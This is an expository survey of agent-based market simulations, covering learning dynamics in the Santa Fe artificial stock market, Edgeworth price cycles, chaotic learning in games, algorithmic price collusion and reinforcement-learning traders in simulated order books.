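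Prices did come close to equilibrium when agents could switch between the two ways of learning and their intensity of choice β was low. Agents considered switching when their payoff was lower than they had come to expect, and then chose by the softmax rule. For β up to 4, the average price of good 1 stayed within about 3% of equilibrium, but it was 15% too high at β = 5 and 46% too high at β = 7. Even when the average was close to equilibrium, owners of different goods still valued good 1 somewhat differently. At β = 3, owners of good 1 valued it at 0.90 and owners of good 3 at 1.04.

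A high β is harmful here because it can make agents switch too rarely, whereas in the stock market it makes too many traders switch at once. Chen and colleagues' agents add each day's payoff only to the score of the method they have just used, and the scores are scaled to add up to 1. An agent whose whole score comes from one method picks the other 27% of the time at β = 1, but only about once in 22,000 choices at β = 10, so early luck can lock it into one method. At β of 7 or 8, imitators earned about four times as much as innovators, yet the innovators hardly ever switched. At low β, around 20 agents switched each day, so innovators could correct their mistakes by copying others, and imitators could test the prices they had copied.

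The agents also differ from Scarf's in wanting only the two goods they do not own, which makes equilibrium easier to reach. If good 1 costs 1.1, demand for it is about 5% below supply, and an auctioneer would lower its price, so small deviations would die out under the standard procedure. The failures in these simulations therefore come from how the agents learn, and the successes do not show that learning overcomes the circling in Scarf's original example.

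Even when 10% of agents knew the equilibrium prices and held firmly to them, average prices strayed from equilibrium by 5% to 10% at β = 5, compared with about 1% at β = 1. Chen, Chie and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneity, Price Discovery and Inequality in an Agent-Based Scarf Economy*, gave each agent its own β. When these values were spread evenly between 0 and 8, average prices were within 6% of equilibrium, but when they clustered around 8, the average price of one good was 51% too high. Agents with a high β who had become stuck as imitators mostly stayed near equilibrium prices, while the largest errors came from those stuck as innovators, who no longer compared their prices with anyone else's.

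## The Santa Fe artificial stock market and the speed of learning

Brock and Hommes's stock traders choose among a few rules that never change. In the Santa Fe artificial stock market, a simulation dating from 1989, traders also invent new rules and discard those that forecast badly. *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market* (Arthur, Holland and colleagues, 1996) found that the market's behavior depends on how often traders revise their rules. When they did so rarely, the price settled near its rational-expectations level. When they did so four times as often, they traded heavily and caused small bubbles and crashes. Later work confirms that the speed of learning matters but casts doubt on the claim that fast learners discover trend following.

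### How a rule works

The market has 25 traders and 25 shares. Traders can also hold a bond that pays interest at a fixed rate r. The stock's dividend moves slowly around an average:

dividend(t) = average + 0.95·(dividend(t−1) − average) + random shock

As in Brock and Hommes's model, the number of shares a trader wants is the expected excess return divided by λσ², where λ measures the dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the trader's own forecast errors. The price adjusts until traders together want exactly 25 shares.

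Suppose r is 10%, the average dividend is 10 and λσ² is 2. When the dividend is 10, the rational-expectations price is 80. Traders then expect next period's price and dividend to add up to 90. Investing 80 in bonds would yield 88, so each trader wants (90 − 88)/2 = 1 share.

The traders do not know this solution. Each has 100 rules of the form "if these conditions hold, forecast a·(price + dividend) + b". The conditions refer to 12 yes-or-no facts about the market. Six compare the price with the dividend, which shows whether the stock is cheap. Four show whether the price is above its average over the last 5, 10, 100 or 500 periods, which a trend follower would want to know. The last two are controls, one always true and one always false. For each fact, a rule can require "yes", require "no" or ignore it.

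Suppose the price is 80, which is above its five-period average. One rule applies when the price is above that average and no higher than dividend/r, whatever the other ten facts are. Here dividend/r is 100, so the rule applies. With a = 0.96 and b = 4.5, it forecasts 0.96·90 + 4.5 = 90.9, and a trader who relies on it wants 1.45 shares at a price of 80.

Traders base their forecasts on the most accurate of the rules that currently apply. After each period they move the error score of every rule that applied 1/75 of the way towards its latest squared error. If the outcome is 93.9, the rule's forecast was 3 too low, so its squared error is 9 and an error score of 4 rises to 4.07. Traders therefore judge rules by accuracy, whereas those in Brock and Hommes's model judge them by profit. Arthur and colleagues believed the two criteria would give similar results, but had not proved it.

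From time to time, a genetic algorithm replaces some of each trader's rules. *A Corrected Version of the Santa Fe Institute Artificial Stock Market Model* (Ehrentreich, 2004) describes a version that replaces the worst 20. Most new rules come from mutation, which copies a fairly accurate rule with small random changes. The rest come from crossover, which combines two rules. Suppose one parent is the rule above, with a = 0.96 and an error score of 4. The other requires the price to be above its 5-period and 10-period averages, with a = 0.91 and an error score of 6. For each fact, the new rule copies one parent at random, so it might keep only the condition about the 5-period average. Its value of a is an average weighted towards the more accurate parent, 0.6·0.96 + 0.4·0.91 = 0.94.

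### Slow and fast revision

Arthur and colleagues ran the market 25 times at each of two learning speeds, for 250,000 periods per run. Traders revised their rules every 1,000 periods on average in the slow runs and every 250 in the fast ones. Two other settings differed, but the researchers report much the same results when they changed only the frequency of revision.

In the slow runs, the price soon reached its rational-expectations level. Most traders' forecasts were nearly right, so the price they set revealed the errors in any different forecast. Conditions about trends gradually disappeared from the rules.

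In the fast runs, the price followed almost the same path at a slightly lower level, because traders saw more risk. The gap between the two paths showed temporary bubbles and crashes. Trend conditions became more common until about period 150,000 and were still present after a million periods in informal tests. Trading volume was about three times that of the slow runs. Volatile periods tended to cluster, as they do for IBM shares.

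These effects were modest. Excess kurtosis, a measure of extreme moves that is zero for a normal distribution, rose from 0.01 to 0.34, and the standard deviation of returns stayed at 2.10. Most of the price movement still came from the dividend.

Arthur and colleagues' explanation is that unusual rules can support one another if enough traders hold them at once. In the example, if all 25 traders use the rule with a = 0.96, the price rises from 80 to 86.4. If the dividend stays at 10, the next price and dividend add up to 96.4, and the traders' forecast is too high by 0.6. A trader using the rational-expectations rule (a = 0.95, b = 4.5) would be wrong by 0.3. Chance surprises are typically about 2, so traders need many periods to discover which rule is better. But after five periods at 86.4, the price is no longer above its five-period average, so the rule stops applying and the price falls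 back.

The traders also kept adapting to one another. In early experiments, the researchers saved the rules of successful traders and put these traders back into the market much later. The reinserted traders did worse than average because the market had changed.

### A bias in the mutations

Ehrentreich found that the growing number of trend conditions was largely an artefact of the mutation procedure. When mutation selects a condition, it has a two-in-three chance of turning it into "ignore", and the same chance of turning a selected "ignore" into a condition. Because rules ignore nearly all the facts, mutation adds many more conditions than it removes. If 5% of the entries it selects are conditions, about 65% are conditions afterwards. Faster revision means more mutation and therefore more conditions, whether or not they help.

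The market's penalty for each condition was supposed to remove useless ones, but even a very high penalty hardly reduced their number. Traders also used general rules much more often than specific ones, so the presence of trend conditions did not prove that anyone was trading on them. The bias should also affect the two control conditions, which makes them a better baseline than the slow runs.

Ehrentreich then changed the procedure so that mutation would, on average, leave the share of conditions unchanged. In the long run, traders dropped all conditions at every speed of revision. But when the dividend followed a regular pattern, they learned to use conditions to recognise it and became richer than traders who had no access to conditions.

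The speed of learning still affected prices and trading, as the table shows. The fourth column gives the share of runs in which a statistical test detected volatility clusters.

| Periods between revisions | Mutation | Excess kurtosis | Runs with volatility clusters | Trading volume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | original | 0.07 | 44% | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | corrected | 0.00 | 20% | 0.24 |
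| 250 | original | 0.32 | 100% | 0.71 |
| 250 | corrected | 0.00 | 40% | 0.27 |
| 20 | corrected | 0.05 | 48% | 0.88 |
| 1 | corrected | 9.05 | 100% | 1.36 |

With the correction, the market is nearly as calm when traders revise their rules every 250 periods as when they revise them every 1,000. Ehrentreich suggests that this is because rules with fewer conditions apply more often, which gives traders more good rules to choose from. Extreme moves become frequent when traders revise every period, but the correlation between one period's surprise and the next is then 0.49, far higher than in real markets. Revising every second period looks more realistic, with a correlation of 0.06 and volatility clusters in 84% of runs. Ehrentreich concludes that the market's creators were "almost right, but for the wrong reason".

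The corrected mutation also has a weakness, as Ehrentreich (2002) acknowledges in *The Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market Re-Examined*, because it cannot restore a trader's conditions once none are left. When conditions carried no penalty, some traders ended up with none and others with conditions on every fact, apparently by chance. Traders with the original mutation also became just as rich as those with the corrected one. So trend conditions seem to make little difference in this market, and it is not clear that traders learned to avoid them. Ehrentreich's later book, *Agent-Based Modeling*, similarly concludes that when selection is weak, a trading rule's survival does not show that it is among the fittest.

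It also matters whether traders would choose to learn fast. An earlier analysis of the original market concluded that each trader gains by revising more often, even though everyone earns less as a result. Ehrentreich found that in the corrected market, fast learners gained only until the price came close to equilibrium.

### Why long memories do not take over

Blake LeBaron, one of the Santa Fe market's creators, later let traders with different memories compete in *Heterogeneous Gain Learning and the Dynamics of Asset Prices* (2012). The main difference between these traders is the weight they put on recent data, called the gain. Each week, a trend follower moves its expected weekly return towards the latest return by a fraction equal to the gain. LeBaron used five gains, with half-lives from 1 to 50 years. With a half-life of one year, a return from a year ago has half the weight of today's.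 If the stock loses 20% in a week, a trend follower with this half-life lowers its forecast of the annual return by about 14 percentage points, while one with a half-life of 50 years lowers it by only 0.3 points. *Mesoscale effects of trader learning behaviors in financial markets* varies a similar learning rate among traders trained by reinforcement learning.

Besides trend followers, the market has fundamentalists, who estimate how the price/dividend ratio predicts returns; short-term traders, who look for patterns in the last three weekly returns; and buy-and-hold investors. Traders also estimate risk from past forecast errors, and can use a different memory for this than for returns. Successful strategies gain wealth, and traders sometimes switch to a rule that would have served them better.

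When all traders had memories with half-lives of at least 40 years, returns were close to normally distributed and showed no volatility clusters. The 2010 version of the paper identifies this outcome as the rational-expectations equilibrium. With the full range of memory lengths, the price rose slowly above fundamental value and then crashed. Returns had fat tails, and large moves clustered for up to a year.

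The process that generates dividends never changes, but trading makes volatility change over time. Traders with long memories therefore don't necessarily win, even though they have more data. The shortest memory improved forecasts of variance by about 15% compared with always predicting the long-run average. Traders with short memories help create the volatility clusters that make a short memory useful. Estimated utility was similar for all five memories used to forecast variance, so none drove out the others, though LeBaron cautions that these estimates are noisy.

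Short memories weaken the fundamentalists in particular. During a long bubble, those with short memories no longer remember high prices leading to low returns, so they lose confidence that the price will fall. After a crash, the stock is cheap, but their estimate of risk has jumped, so some sell when they would otherwise buy.

Calm periods also leave the market more vulnerable to crashes. As estimated risk falls, traders move more of their wealth into the stock, up to a limit of 95%. Suppose an investor with $100 keeps half of it in the stock. If the price falls by 20%, the investor has $40 in stock and $50 in cash, and must buy $5 more stock to return to half. An investor who keeps 95% in the stock must buy only about $1 more. Near the top of a bubble, traders therefore do little of this automatic buying, which could otherwise help stop a fall.

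LeBaron tested the explanation by removing parts of the model. When traders' memories had half-lives of only one to five years, the price shot up and crashed quickly, without long periods of high volatility. Long-lasting bubbles seem to require a mixture of memory lengths. When traders could not switch rules and only wealth moved between strategies, returns still looked realistic, so selection by wealth did not eliminate short memories either.

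The short-term traders had very little wealth, but without them each week's return had a correlation of about 0.2 with the previous week's. They removed this correlation so thoroughly that they had almost nothing left to earn from it. No traders did the same for bubbles, which took much longer to correct.

### Two investors who optimise

The traders in these markets follow rules of thumb, and their lack of sophistication might explain the instability. Robert Lucas, whose asset-pricing model is standard in economics, expected even fairly crude learning from experience to bring investors close to rational expectations. *Complex Dynamics in Equilibrium Asset Pricing Models with Boundedly Rational, Heterogeneous Agents* (Beaumont, Guan and Kercheval, 2013) tests this with two investors who plan their spending and saving over an infinite future. Both know the probabilities of future dividends,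 but neither knows the other's wealth, holdings or attitude to risk, so they cannot work out the equilibrium price.

Each investor guesses that the price will be v times the dividend, finds the best plan given that guess, and trades. Trading sets the actual ratio of price to dividend, and the investor moves the guess a fraction η of the way towards it. This fraction, between 0 and 1, is the speed of learning. The second investor has a risk aversion of 1 and spends 5% of wealth whatever the guess, so the outcome depends on the first investor's η and risk aversion γ.

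Suppose γ is below 1. The first investor then ends up with all the shares if the market settles. Near that equilibrium, each adjustment multiplies an error in the guess by

1 − η/γ

The price converges if γ is greater than η/2. With γ = 0.18, the multiplier is about −0.67 when η = 0.3, so errors die out, and about −2.33 when η = 0.6, so they grow. As γ falls below η/2, the price cycles between two values, then goes through longer cycles and becomes chaotic. At very low γ it diverges. In the chaotic case with γ = 0.18 and η = 0.6, the price/dividend ratio moved between about 22 and 70, around an equilibrium of about 27, and the investors never stopped trading.

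The cause is negative feedback, as among the farmers. An investor who guesses too high a ratio expects a low return and, with γ below 1, saves less, which lowers the actual price. At γ = 0.18, a guess 1 too high makes the actual ratio about 4.6 too low. Slow learning keeps the investor from overreacting to this error.

Because η is below 1, the market can be unstable only if γ is below 0.5. Beaumont and colleagues note that macroeconomists usually assume γ is above 2, while experiments often find it is below 1. For γ between 1 and about 29.5, the market also converges, but the second investor ends up with all the shares.

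The condition for stability does not depend on the second investor. A single investor who owned every share and learned this way would face the same instability. Not knowing the other's preferences forces an investor to learn the price by trial, but the overreaction comes from how that investor learns.

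## Sellers who learn their prices from profit

Most shops and websites post a price and wait for buyers, whereas a share price results from everyone's orders. A seller can learn what to charge by trying different prices and returning to those that have earned the most profit. But the profit from each price depends on what rivals charge, and the rivals are learning too. Such sellers can undercut one another in an endless cycle. If their prices do settle, it may be well above the competitive level.

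### A price war between two shops

Suppose two shops sell the same good, which costs them nothing to supply. Prices are whole numbers from 1 to 6. Each turn, six buyers each buy one unit from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Each shop also has two loyal buyers who each buy one unit from it whatever the price. Shop A starts at 6, and the shops then take turns choosing the price that earns the most against the rival's current price. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, call this rule best reply dynamics.

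| Turn | Shop that moves | Its new price | Rival's price | Its profit | Rival's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | B | 5 | 6 | 40 | 12 |
| 2 | A | 4 | 5 | 32 | 10 |
| 3 | B | 3 | 4 | 24 | 8 |
| 4 | A | 2 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| 5 | B | 6 | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| 6 | A | 5 | 6 | 40 | 12 |

On turn 5, shop B would earn 8 by undercutting again and 10 by matching its rival. It earns 12 by giving up the buyers who compare prices and charging its two loyal buyers 6 each. Shop A then undercuts that price, and the cycle of undercutting starts again. Economists call this an Edgeworth cycle, after Francis Edgeworth. In his model, sellers had limited capacity, so one who raised the price could still sell to customers the cheaper seller couldn't serve. Without loyal buyers or limited capacity, a shop would gain nothing by raising its price, and both would stay at the lowest price on the list.

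Over a full cycle, each shop earns an average of 17.6 per turn. Each would earn 30 if both stayed at 6, but the best reply to 6 is always 5.

A shop that also counted the next turn's profit would instead cut straight to 2 when the rival charged 4, because the rival would then return to 6 sooner. Against a rival that considers only the current turn, it would earn an average of 20.5 per turn, and the rival would earn 16.

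Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald found price wars of this kind around 2000 in simulations of software agents that set prices for online sellers. Tesauro and Kephart then gave two such sellers Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning agent estimates the value of each action in each situation by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of later rewards. This foresight made the price wars milder and in some cases ended them.

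### Sellers who know nothing about their rivals

The two shops can see each other's prices and work out the best reply, but Vidal and Durfee (1998), in *Learning Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy*, simulated sellers who had to learn from their own profits alone. Their market was a simplified version of a digital library in which software agents trade services such as web searches. A buyer asks for bids, each of eight sellers names a price, and the buyer picks one. Each seller keeps an estimate of the profit at every price. After each auction, it compares the profit it made with its estimate for the price it bid, and moves that estimate towards the profit by a fraction η (the learning rate) of the difference. The profit is zero if another seller won. Sellers usually bid the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes explore by bidding at random.

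Prices settled when all sellers offered the same quality but kept fluctuating when quality differed, as buyers searched for the price that brought the best quality on average and sellers searched for the price that buyers favoured. These buyers learned only the quality of what they bought at each price, not which seller had supplied it, so sellers of low-quality goods could charge as much as sellers of good ones. The average price at first rose as more sellers offered lower quality.

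In individual runs, the price often settled temporarily, until a seller happened to explore and found a more profitable one. Vidal and Durfee report that higher learning and exploration rates made prices fluctuate more and shortened these stable periods. At a higher learning rate, a seller's profit estimate for a price falls faster once that price stops winning auctions. With η = 0.1, the lowest rate in the simulations, an estimate of 4 falls below 2 only after seven lost auctions, while with η = 0.5 it takes two. If each of the eight sellers explores by bidding at random 5% of the time, about a third of all auctions include at least one random bid.

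When prices fluctuated, a seller that predicted rivals' bids from their past bids won more auctions than the simple learners did. Its share of wins grew roughly in proportion to how often the price changed, and it gained nothing when prices had settled. Its profit also shrank as other sellers began predicting bids, and once more than four did, a simple learner with goods of the same quality earned more. Predicting bids also didn't help against buyers who remembered the quality of each seller's goods.

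### Why learning can go in circles

The two shops cycle because every price on the list has another that beats it, as every move does in rock–paper–scissors. The only equilibrium in that game is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. Unlike the shops, Brock and Hommes's traders cycle because they switch between fundamental value and trend.

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied two players who learn this game from rewards. Each player gradually changes how often they choose each move:

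growth rate of a move's frequency = the move's payoff − the player's average payoff

A player gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In a draw, the first player gets d and the second gets −d, so the game is zero-sum.

In this game, the product of the six frequencies stays constant because their growth rates add up to zero. Whatever the second player does, one of the first player's moves wins, one loses and one draws, so the payoffs of the three moves add up to d. If the first player's average payoff is m, the growth rates of the first player's three frequencies therefore add up to d − 3m. The second player's add up to −d + 3m, so the two sums cancel.

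This product is highest at equilibrium, where it equals (1/3)⁶, or about 0.00137. Suppose the first player starts with 50% rock, 1% paper and 49% scissors, and the second with 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. The product is then about 0.00008 and stays there, so the players can never reach equilibrium. They also can't give up a move entirely, because the product would change if any frequency fell below about 0.8%. Their frequencies therefore keep changing within these limits.

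This motion is regular if draws pay nothing, but it may be chaotic if draws favour one player, depending on the starting point. With d = 0.25, Sato and colleagues found chaos when the first player in the example above started with 1%, 2% or 3% paper, but regular motion at 4% and 5%. In the most chaotic of these cases, a small difference in the starting point doubles in about 14 units of the model's time. Chaotic play is much harder to predict than regular cycles, which the researchers argue are unlikely to last among intelligent players because anyone who noticed the pattern could exploit it.

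Despite this chaos, the players earn on average what they would at equilibrium, though their earnings swing more. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes a more harmful kind of chaos, in which agents who have largely shared interests and learn in steps of fixed size keep failing to coordinate. They waste a common resource and earn less on average than they would at equilibrium.

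The constant product also depends on perfect memory and very small adjustments. Sato and Crutchfield (2003), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, showed that when memory fades, learning can converge to a regular cycle or to chaotic motion. Larger steps move players away from equilibrium in the coin game Matching Pennies. Bichler and colleagues simulated players who each move their probabilities a small step in the direction that raises their own payoff. The players' combined step is always at right angles to the line back to equilibrium, so it takes them slightly further away. With the simulation's step size of 0.05, the distance grows by 0.5% per step and doubles in about 140 steps.

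People's choices also seem to cycle. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, found persistent cycles in laboratory groups whose members played against randomly chosen partners.

### How often learning fails to settle

Rock–paper–scissors might be a special case, so several researchers have generated games at random to see how often learning settles. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) gave each of two players 50 possible moves and drew the payoffs at random. The players kept a score for every move, with fading memory w, and chose by the softmax rule with intensity of choice β.

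A long memory enlarges lasting differences in the score, so how strongly the players respond depends on β/(1 − w). With β = 0.01, this ratio is 1 if w is 0.99 and 10 if w is 0.999. Learning mostly settled when memory was short and one player's gain was nearly the other's loss, and mostly failed to settle when memory was long and the two players' payoffs were unrelated. In the version published in 2013, Galla and Farmer found that learning can lead to a single resting point, to one of a great many, or to chaos.

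In the chaotic cases, a move could be very popular briefly and then almost disappear for a long time. The players' total payoff alternated between calm periods and bursts of large changes, much like volatility in financial markets. Galla and Farmer suggest that these bursts may be a general property of complicated games. They add that the values of β and memory estimated from experiments with people are near or inside the chaotic range, although most of those experiments used games with only a few moves.

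Pangallo and colleagues asked how much the chain of best replies reveals about other ways of learning. In the example of the two shops, the chain is one cycle through five prices with no resting point. Other games have both, and the players' starting point determines where they end up. As a rough forecast of how often learning fails, the researchers used

number of moves in cycles / (number of moves in cycles + number of resting points)

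where moves are counted for one player. A game with one cycle of two moves and one resting point scores 2/3, while the shops score 1. The researchers simulated 1,000 random games with 20 moves per player, under six learning rules that included reinforcement learning and a rule that anticipates the opponent. The forecast explained more than three quarters of the variation in failure rates between groups of games with the same cycles and resting points.

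Cycles of best replies become more common as games become more complicated and competitive. With 10 moves per player and a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs, only 2.7% of games had no such cycle. Galla and Farmer's learners, by contrast, settled most easily when their interests were opposed. Competition does most to prevent settling when players respond strongly to any advantage. A player who always makes the best reply can settle only on a single move, but learners with a low β and a short memory respond weakly, so they can settle on a random mixture of moves.

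*Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) gives exact results for two extremes, games where the players' payoffs are exactly opposed and games where they are identical. With 10 moves per player, only about one random game in 9,200 with opposed payoffs has a pair of moves that are best replies to each other. Games with identical payoffs have about five such pairs on average, and play cannot cycle because every best reply that changes a player's move raises the shared payoff. Sellers fall between these extremes because they compete for customers but all gain if prices are high.

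*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) found that in games with many moves, the range of conditions in which learning settles shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows.

It is unclear how far this applies to real markets, because their payoffs are not random. If a seller's profit changes smoothly with its price, for example, neighbouring prices earn similar amounts, unlike neighbouring moves in a random game. Pangallo and colleagues acknowledge that real games may be special, but think that, if so, someone should explain why.

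### Markets in which learning converges

Bichler and colleagues' survey covers several kinds of game in which learning is known to converge. One is the potential game, in which any player who improves their own payoff also raises a single function that is the same for all players. Another is the game of strategic complements, in which a higher choice by one player makes a higher choice more attractive to the others. Prices are often complements, since a shop can charge more when its rival does. In the example, the shops' prices are complements only when the rival charges 3 or more. A shop's best reply falls from 5 to 2 as its rival's price falls from 6 to 3, but jumps to 6 when the rival's price falls to 2.

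A third condition, strong monotonicity, requires roughly that players' own choices affect their incentives more than their rivals' choices do. Bichler and colleagues illustrate it with two firms that choose quantities q₁ and q₂ and have no costs. The market price is 1 − (q₁ + q₂)/2. The first firm's profit rises with its quantity at the rate

1 − q₁ − q₂/2

so its own quantity matters twice as much as its rival's. In equilibrium each firm produces 2/3 and the price is 1/3. Suppose each firm repeatedly changes its quantity by η times this rate. An error that both firms share is then multiplied by 1 − 1.5η at each step, and an error in opposite directions by 1 − 0.5η. With η = 0.1, these multipliers are 0.85 and 0.95, so both errors die out. The firms overshoot and move ever further from equilibrium only if η exceeds 4/3.

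This guarantee can disappear if the firms must choose quantities from a fixed list. If quantities must be multiples of 1/7, the market has three equilibria: both firms produce 5/7, or either one produces 5/7 and the other 4/7. When both produce 5/7, either can switch to 4/7 without losing profit, so neither has a reason to stay at 5/7. Prices in the three equilibria are all between 0.29 and 0.36, so this probably matters little in practice. But many pricing algorithms work only with lists, and proofs for continuous prices or quantities do not automatically apply to them.

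When players choose from a finite list of actions, whether they learn an equilibrium depends largely on whether it is strict, meaning that any player who deviates from it alone does worse. Players who start near a strict equilibrium and adjust in small enough steps will reach it. Equilibria that require players to randomise are never strict, which is why learners can fail to settle in Matching Pennies. Players who start far from a strict equilibrium may never reach it, even when the game has no other strict equilibrium, as Bichler and colleagues showed by constructing an example.

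### Settling at too high a price

Convergence benefits buyers only if the price is competitive. In the example of the two shops, each earns 30 per turn if both charge 6. A shop that cuts its price to 5 earns 40 on that turn, but only 10 on the next, when its rival undercuts it. After two turns it has earned 50 instead of 60, and it falls further behind as the price war goes on. A shop that has learned to expect this reaction earns more by keeping its price at 6.

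Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020 that Q-learning sellers can learn to keep prices high without communicating. Their sellers remembered the previous round's prices and usually ended up charging well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Klein (2021) studied Q-learning sellers who take turns setting prices. When these sellers had few prices to choose from, they often settled on a high fixed price. With more prices available, they were more likely to end in a cycle of undercutting and sudden increases. The average price was still above the competitive level, so repeated price wars don't prove that a market is competitive.

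*The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) proves that learning can also push up the price of an asset. The model has two agents: a market maker, who decides how strongly each trade moves the price, and a market taker, who decides how much to buy or sell. Both want to increase their wealth, which is their cash plus their shares valued at the market price.

Each trade takes place at the price expected for the next period, so neither side expects to profit from the trade itself. What remains is the change in the value of the shares they already hold:

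expected gain = shares held × expected price change

The model excludes short positions, so both agents gain when the price rises. If the maker holds 60 shares and the taker holds 40, a price rise of 1 earns the maker 60 and the taker 40. This is equivalent to giving each agent 50 and then transferring 10 from the taker to the maker. Both benefit from the equal gains, so their interests conflict only over the transfer.

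Foscari and colleagues define the fundamental price as the path the price would take if the same news arrived but trades did not move it. Suppose that the taker buys with probability φ, a purchase raises the price by a fraction u, and a sale lowers it by a fraction v. The price then rises ever further above the fundamental price if

φ·log(1 + u) + (1 − φ)·log(1 − v) > 0

If purchases and sales are equally likely, a purchase raises the price by 2%, and a sale lowers it by 1%, the left side is about 0.0049. The price is then typically twice the fundamental price after about 140 rounds. Foscari and colleagues proved that agents who adjust their behaviour in small steps towards higher expected wealth reach such a combination in finite time. Agents who care about wealth in the distant future have the same incentive.

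The gains are largely on paper, since the two agents hold all the shares and have nobody else to sell them to. Nobody in the model profits from a fall in price either, unlike in Brock and Hommes's market, where fundamentalists sell overpriced shares short. Foscari and colleagues exclude short positions because one trader's short position is another's long position, so they cancel out across the market. But individual short sellers might still stop the price from rising, and researchers can't test this in a model with one agent on each side.

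### Learning sellers in a simulated supply chain

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in Supply Chains* (Hazenberg, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares learning algorithms in a more detailed market. The researchers estimated demand from the sales records of a British online gift retailer. They then simulated four sellers, who all sold the same five products and set prices weekly for two years. They repeated the two-year simulation 30 times so that the sellers could learn.

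Some sellers followed fixed rules, such as adding a markup to costs or pricing slightly below the average of their competitors. The others used one of three learning algorithms. MADQN sellers learned independently, QMIX sellers learned to maximise a joint value, and MADDPG sellers used information about everyone during training but set prices on their own. The table shows markets in which all four sellers were of the same kind.

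| Sellers | Price volatility | Volatility of market shares (percentage points) | Average return per seller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rules | 0.024 | 0.0 | £22,817 |
| MADDPG | 0.052 | 9.5 | £89,861 |
| QMIX | 0.075 | 17.5 | £393,121 |
| MADQN | 0.085 | 22.4 | £997,669 |

Learning sellers changed their prices more and earned far more, but their high returns are weak evidence of skill. In the demand model, a 10% price increase reduces sales by only about 0.7%, so it raises revenue by about 9%. As Hazenberg and colleagues point out, several algorithms exploited this by repeatedly raising prices, which buyers in most markets would not tolerate.

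The volatility figures are also hard to interpret. MADQN and QMIX sellers begin by choosing every price change at random, and the probability of a random choice falls by 0.5% after each two-year run, so it is still about 86% after 30 runs. If the sellers used these settings, most of their price changes were random, and much of the volatility may have nothing to do with how they responded to one another. Volatility was almost as high, at 0.083, when MADQN sellers competed with sellers who followed fixed rules, which also suggests that it came mainly from the learners' random choices.

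## Traders trained by reinforcement learning in simulated exchanges

The Santa Fe traders invent their own rules, but only from conditions that researchers selected. In newer simulations, a neural network turns what a trader sees into an order, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network so that its orders earn more reward. Traders trained this way can take on distinct roles and produce fairly realistic prices. But researchers usually stop the learning before they measure the market, so most of these experiments give little evidence of whether traders would keep adapting to one another.

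### The order book and the trader's task

Most of these simulations use a limit order book, the list of unfilled orders that a stock exchange keeps. Suppose the most anyone will pay for a share is 299 and the least anyone will accept is 301. The mid price is then 300. A trader who bids 301 gets a share immediately and removes an order from the book, which is called taking liquidity. A trader who bids 298 has to wait, but adds an order that others can trade with, which is called supplying liquidity.

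Hashimoto, Takata and colleagues (2026), in *Financial Market as a Self-Organized Ecosystem*, simulated 200 traders. At each of 2,110 steps, one randomly chosen trader submits an order, so each trader acts about ten times. The trader sees eleven numbers. Eight describe its holdings, recent price movements, the orders in the book and a noisy estimate of the gap between price and fundamental value. The other three measure its traits: how poor its information is, how much it dislikes risk and how much weight it gives to future rewards.

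The trader then chooses a quantity and a price margin, each between −1 and 1. At a mid price of 300, a quantity of 0.5 and a margin of 0.2 produce an order to buy 10 shares at 297. With a margin of −0.2, the trader bids 303 and will probably get the shares at once. A policy, the rule that turns observations into probabilities of actions, replaces the scores and softmax choice of the earlier models.

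The reward depends on the trader's job. Fernández Vicente, Fernández Rebollo and García Polo (2021), in *Deep Q-Learning Market Makers in a Multi-Agent Simulated Stock Market*, trained market makers, who quote prices to both buyers and sellers and earn the spread between them. Their reward is

income from the spread + change in the value of shares held − cost of reducing that holding

One learner competed with two market makers whose quotes were random. It earned an average of $159,000 per two-hour session, while the market makers lost $23,000 and $37,000. Learners earned much less when they competed with other learners.

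Some simulators replay recorded orders instead of simulating the other traders. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026), for example, the recorded traders do not change their orders in response to the learners' quotes. Such a simulator can train a trader, but it leaves out most of the feedback loop in which traders move prices and then adapt to them.

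### Training and testing

Experiments usually have a training phase and a test phase. In *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), market makers trained for 150 sessions, or 300 if they had seven competitors. In the test, they always took the action they had learned to value most.

A trader whose policy is frozen in this way can still respond to prices, but it no longer learns from its losses. Prices may still move because of news or the fixed rules, so their movement does not show that learning keeps the market from settling. Price movements during training are ambiguous too, because learners try random actions, as Hazenberg and colleagues' sellers did. A better test would compare traders that keep learning with frozen copies of themselves.

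Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning in Agent-Based Market Simulation*, compared three groups of simulated traders. One group trained for 36,000 steps and kept learning for another 36,000, a second stopped learning after the first 36,000, and a third was untrained. The researchers then had another agent sell heavily for five seconds at a time, with 400-second pauses between sales. The price fell permanently in the untrained group, but not in the other two. The initial training was therefore enough for traders to withstand these sales without further learning.

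A trader can sometimes keep adapting after its network is frozen. The trader in *Adaptive Agents and Data Quality in Agent-Based Financial Markets* (2023) has a network with memory, trained to adjust to new conditions using its recent observations, actions and rewards, so it can change how it trades during a test even if the network stays the same. Other designs let the network keep changing, but within limits. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* includes one version that updates only the network's last layer and another that penalises changes to what the network learned in training.

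### Patient and impatient traders

All 200 traders in Hashimoto and colleagues' market share one network, but they can behave differently because the network takes each trader's traits as input. The least patient trader values a reward five turns ahead at 59% of an immediate one, while the most patient values it at over 99%.

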